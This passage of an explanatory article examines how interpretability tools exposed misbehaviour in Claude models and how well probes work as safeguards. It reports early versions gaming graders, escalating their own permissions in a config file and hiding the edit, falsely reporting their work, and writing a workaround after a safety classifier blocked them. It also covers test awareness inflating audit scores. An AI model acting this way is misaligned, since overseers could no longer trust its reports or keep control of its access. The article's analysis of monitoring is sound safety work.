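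In one flagged transcript, the model searched for files that contained the grading criteria for its task. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt was active. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that this white-box monitoring revealed. It never trained the model directly on the features' activations, which might only have taught the model to suppress them.

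Anthropic also investigated two cases in which early versions hid what they had done. In one, the model edited a configuration file to gain permissions it was not supposed to have, and designed the edit to remove itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for strategic manipulation were active in both, and the verbaliser described the first as "cleanup to avoid detection".

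However, a monitor that read only the model's text could probably have caught both. The model had called its plan for the configuration file "sneaky" and written that the margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

The internals added more in a case where the model used macros against its instructions and included a line in its script declaring that it had used none. The verbaliser's output described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model's text never mentioned a grader. Comparing the script with the instructions would have exposed the false declaration, but not the apparent reason for it.

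Such evidence about motives is uncertain. When the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files, the verbaliser's output mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suggested that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. But the instructions mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the verbaliser might have inferred a grader from traces of those instructions in the activations. Anthropic did not test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behaviour.

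A feature's name can also be a poor guide to its effect. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Weakening the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means, but strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model refused to continue. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the dangerous action and the idea that it is wrong.

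Simpler methods sometimes worked better. Anthropic struggled to use particular features to explain changes in the model's behaviour during training, but had some success searching the training data for key phrases and commands.

### Test awareness in newer Claude models

In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work, the rate was 0.3%. The audits covered higher-stakes subjects, which may explain part of the difference. A probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

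Anthropic then measured how much test awareness might be improving an early version's results. When it subtracted directions related to test awareness from the activations, misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. The model still behaved better than unmodified Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This experiment is more useful than the detection rates alone because it estimates how far the audit can be trusted.

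All Things How, a technology site, reports that suppressing test awareness increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and that Anthropic had not fully resolved the issue before release. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes acts recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

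The main alignment claim for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is about its behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved its best scores to date on the automated audit, which uses thousands of simulated scenarios. Those scores are weaker evidence of alignment if the model recognised the scenarios as tests. METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests advanced AI models, did not resolve this question because it evaluated the model's effect on AI research, not its alignment.

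### Probes as safeguards

Once a model is in use, a developer can run a probe on its activations to detect dangerous requests. This adds very little computation because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. A linear probe on 4,096 activations takes 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion weights takes roughly 8 billion, about 2 million times as many. Having a second language model read every conversation would take far more computation than the probe.

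But even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a probe catches 90% of dangerous requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

The developer could send the flagged requests to a slower classifier that reads the text. This second classifier would examine only about 1% of requests and could remove most of the false alarms, but it could not catch the 10 dangerous requests that the probe missed.

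Any safeguard that classifies requests involves a similar trade-off, whether it reads text or activations. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that it has temporarily chosen a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms. Attackers can also look for requests that a particular safeguard misses. The probes Smith and colleagues tested handled unfamiliar jailbreaks well, but jailbreaks designed to fool the probes would be a harder test.

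### From a finding to a prevented harm

In one incident Anthropic analysed, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script. The model then wrote a workaround, which the classifier also blocked, and then a clean script. SAE features and the verbaliser helped explain what the model had been doing, but the classifier prevented the harm.

An incident report can credit a white-box tool with prevention only if it shows that the tool detected the problem in time and ordinary monitoring did not. Anthropic's monitoring of training transcripts comes closer to this standard, since active features flagged problems and the company sometimes acted on them. But its account does not compare the features with a text-only monitor, which might have flagged many of the same transcripts.

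Developers also choose which cases to publish, and searches that find nothing are less interesting to report. Anthropic presents its flagged transcripts as a few examples out of many, so readers cannot calculate how often the flags were useful. Outside checks can also have limits. METR drafted the summary of its Opus 5.5 evaluation, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

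Even a clear improvement between versions of a model would not show that interpretability caused it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, and that Anthropic considers the final model "greatly improved". Anthropic kept training the model between versions and also had evidence from behavioural tests and internal use, so white-box tools may have contributed a lot to the improvement or very little.
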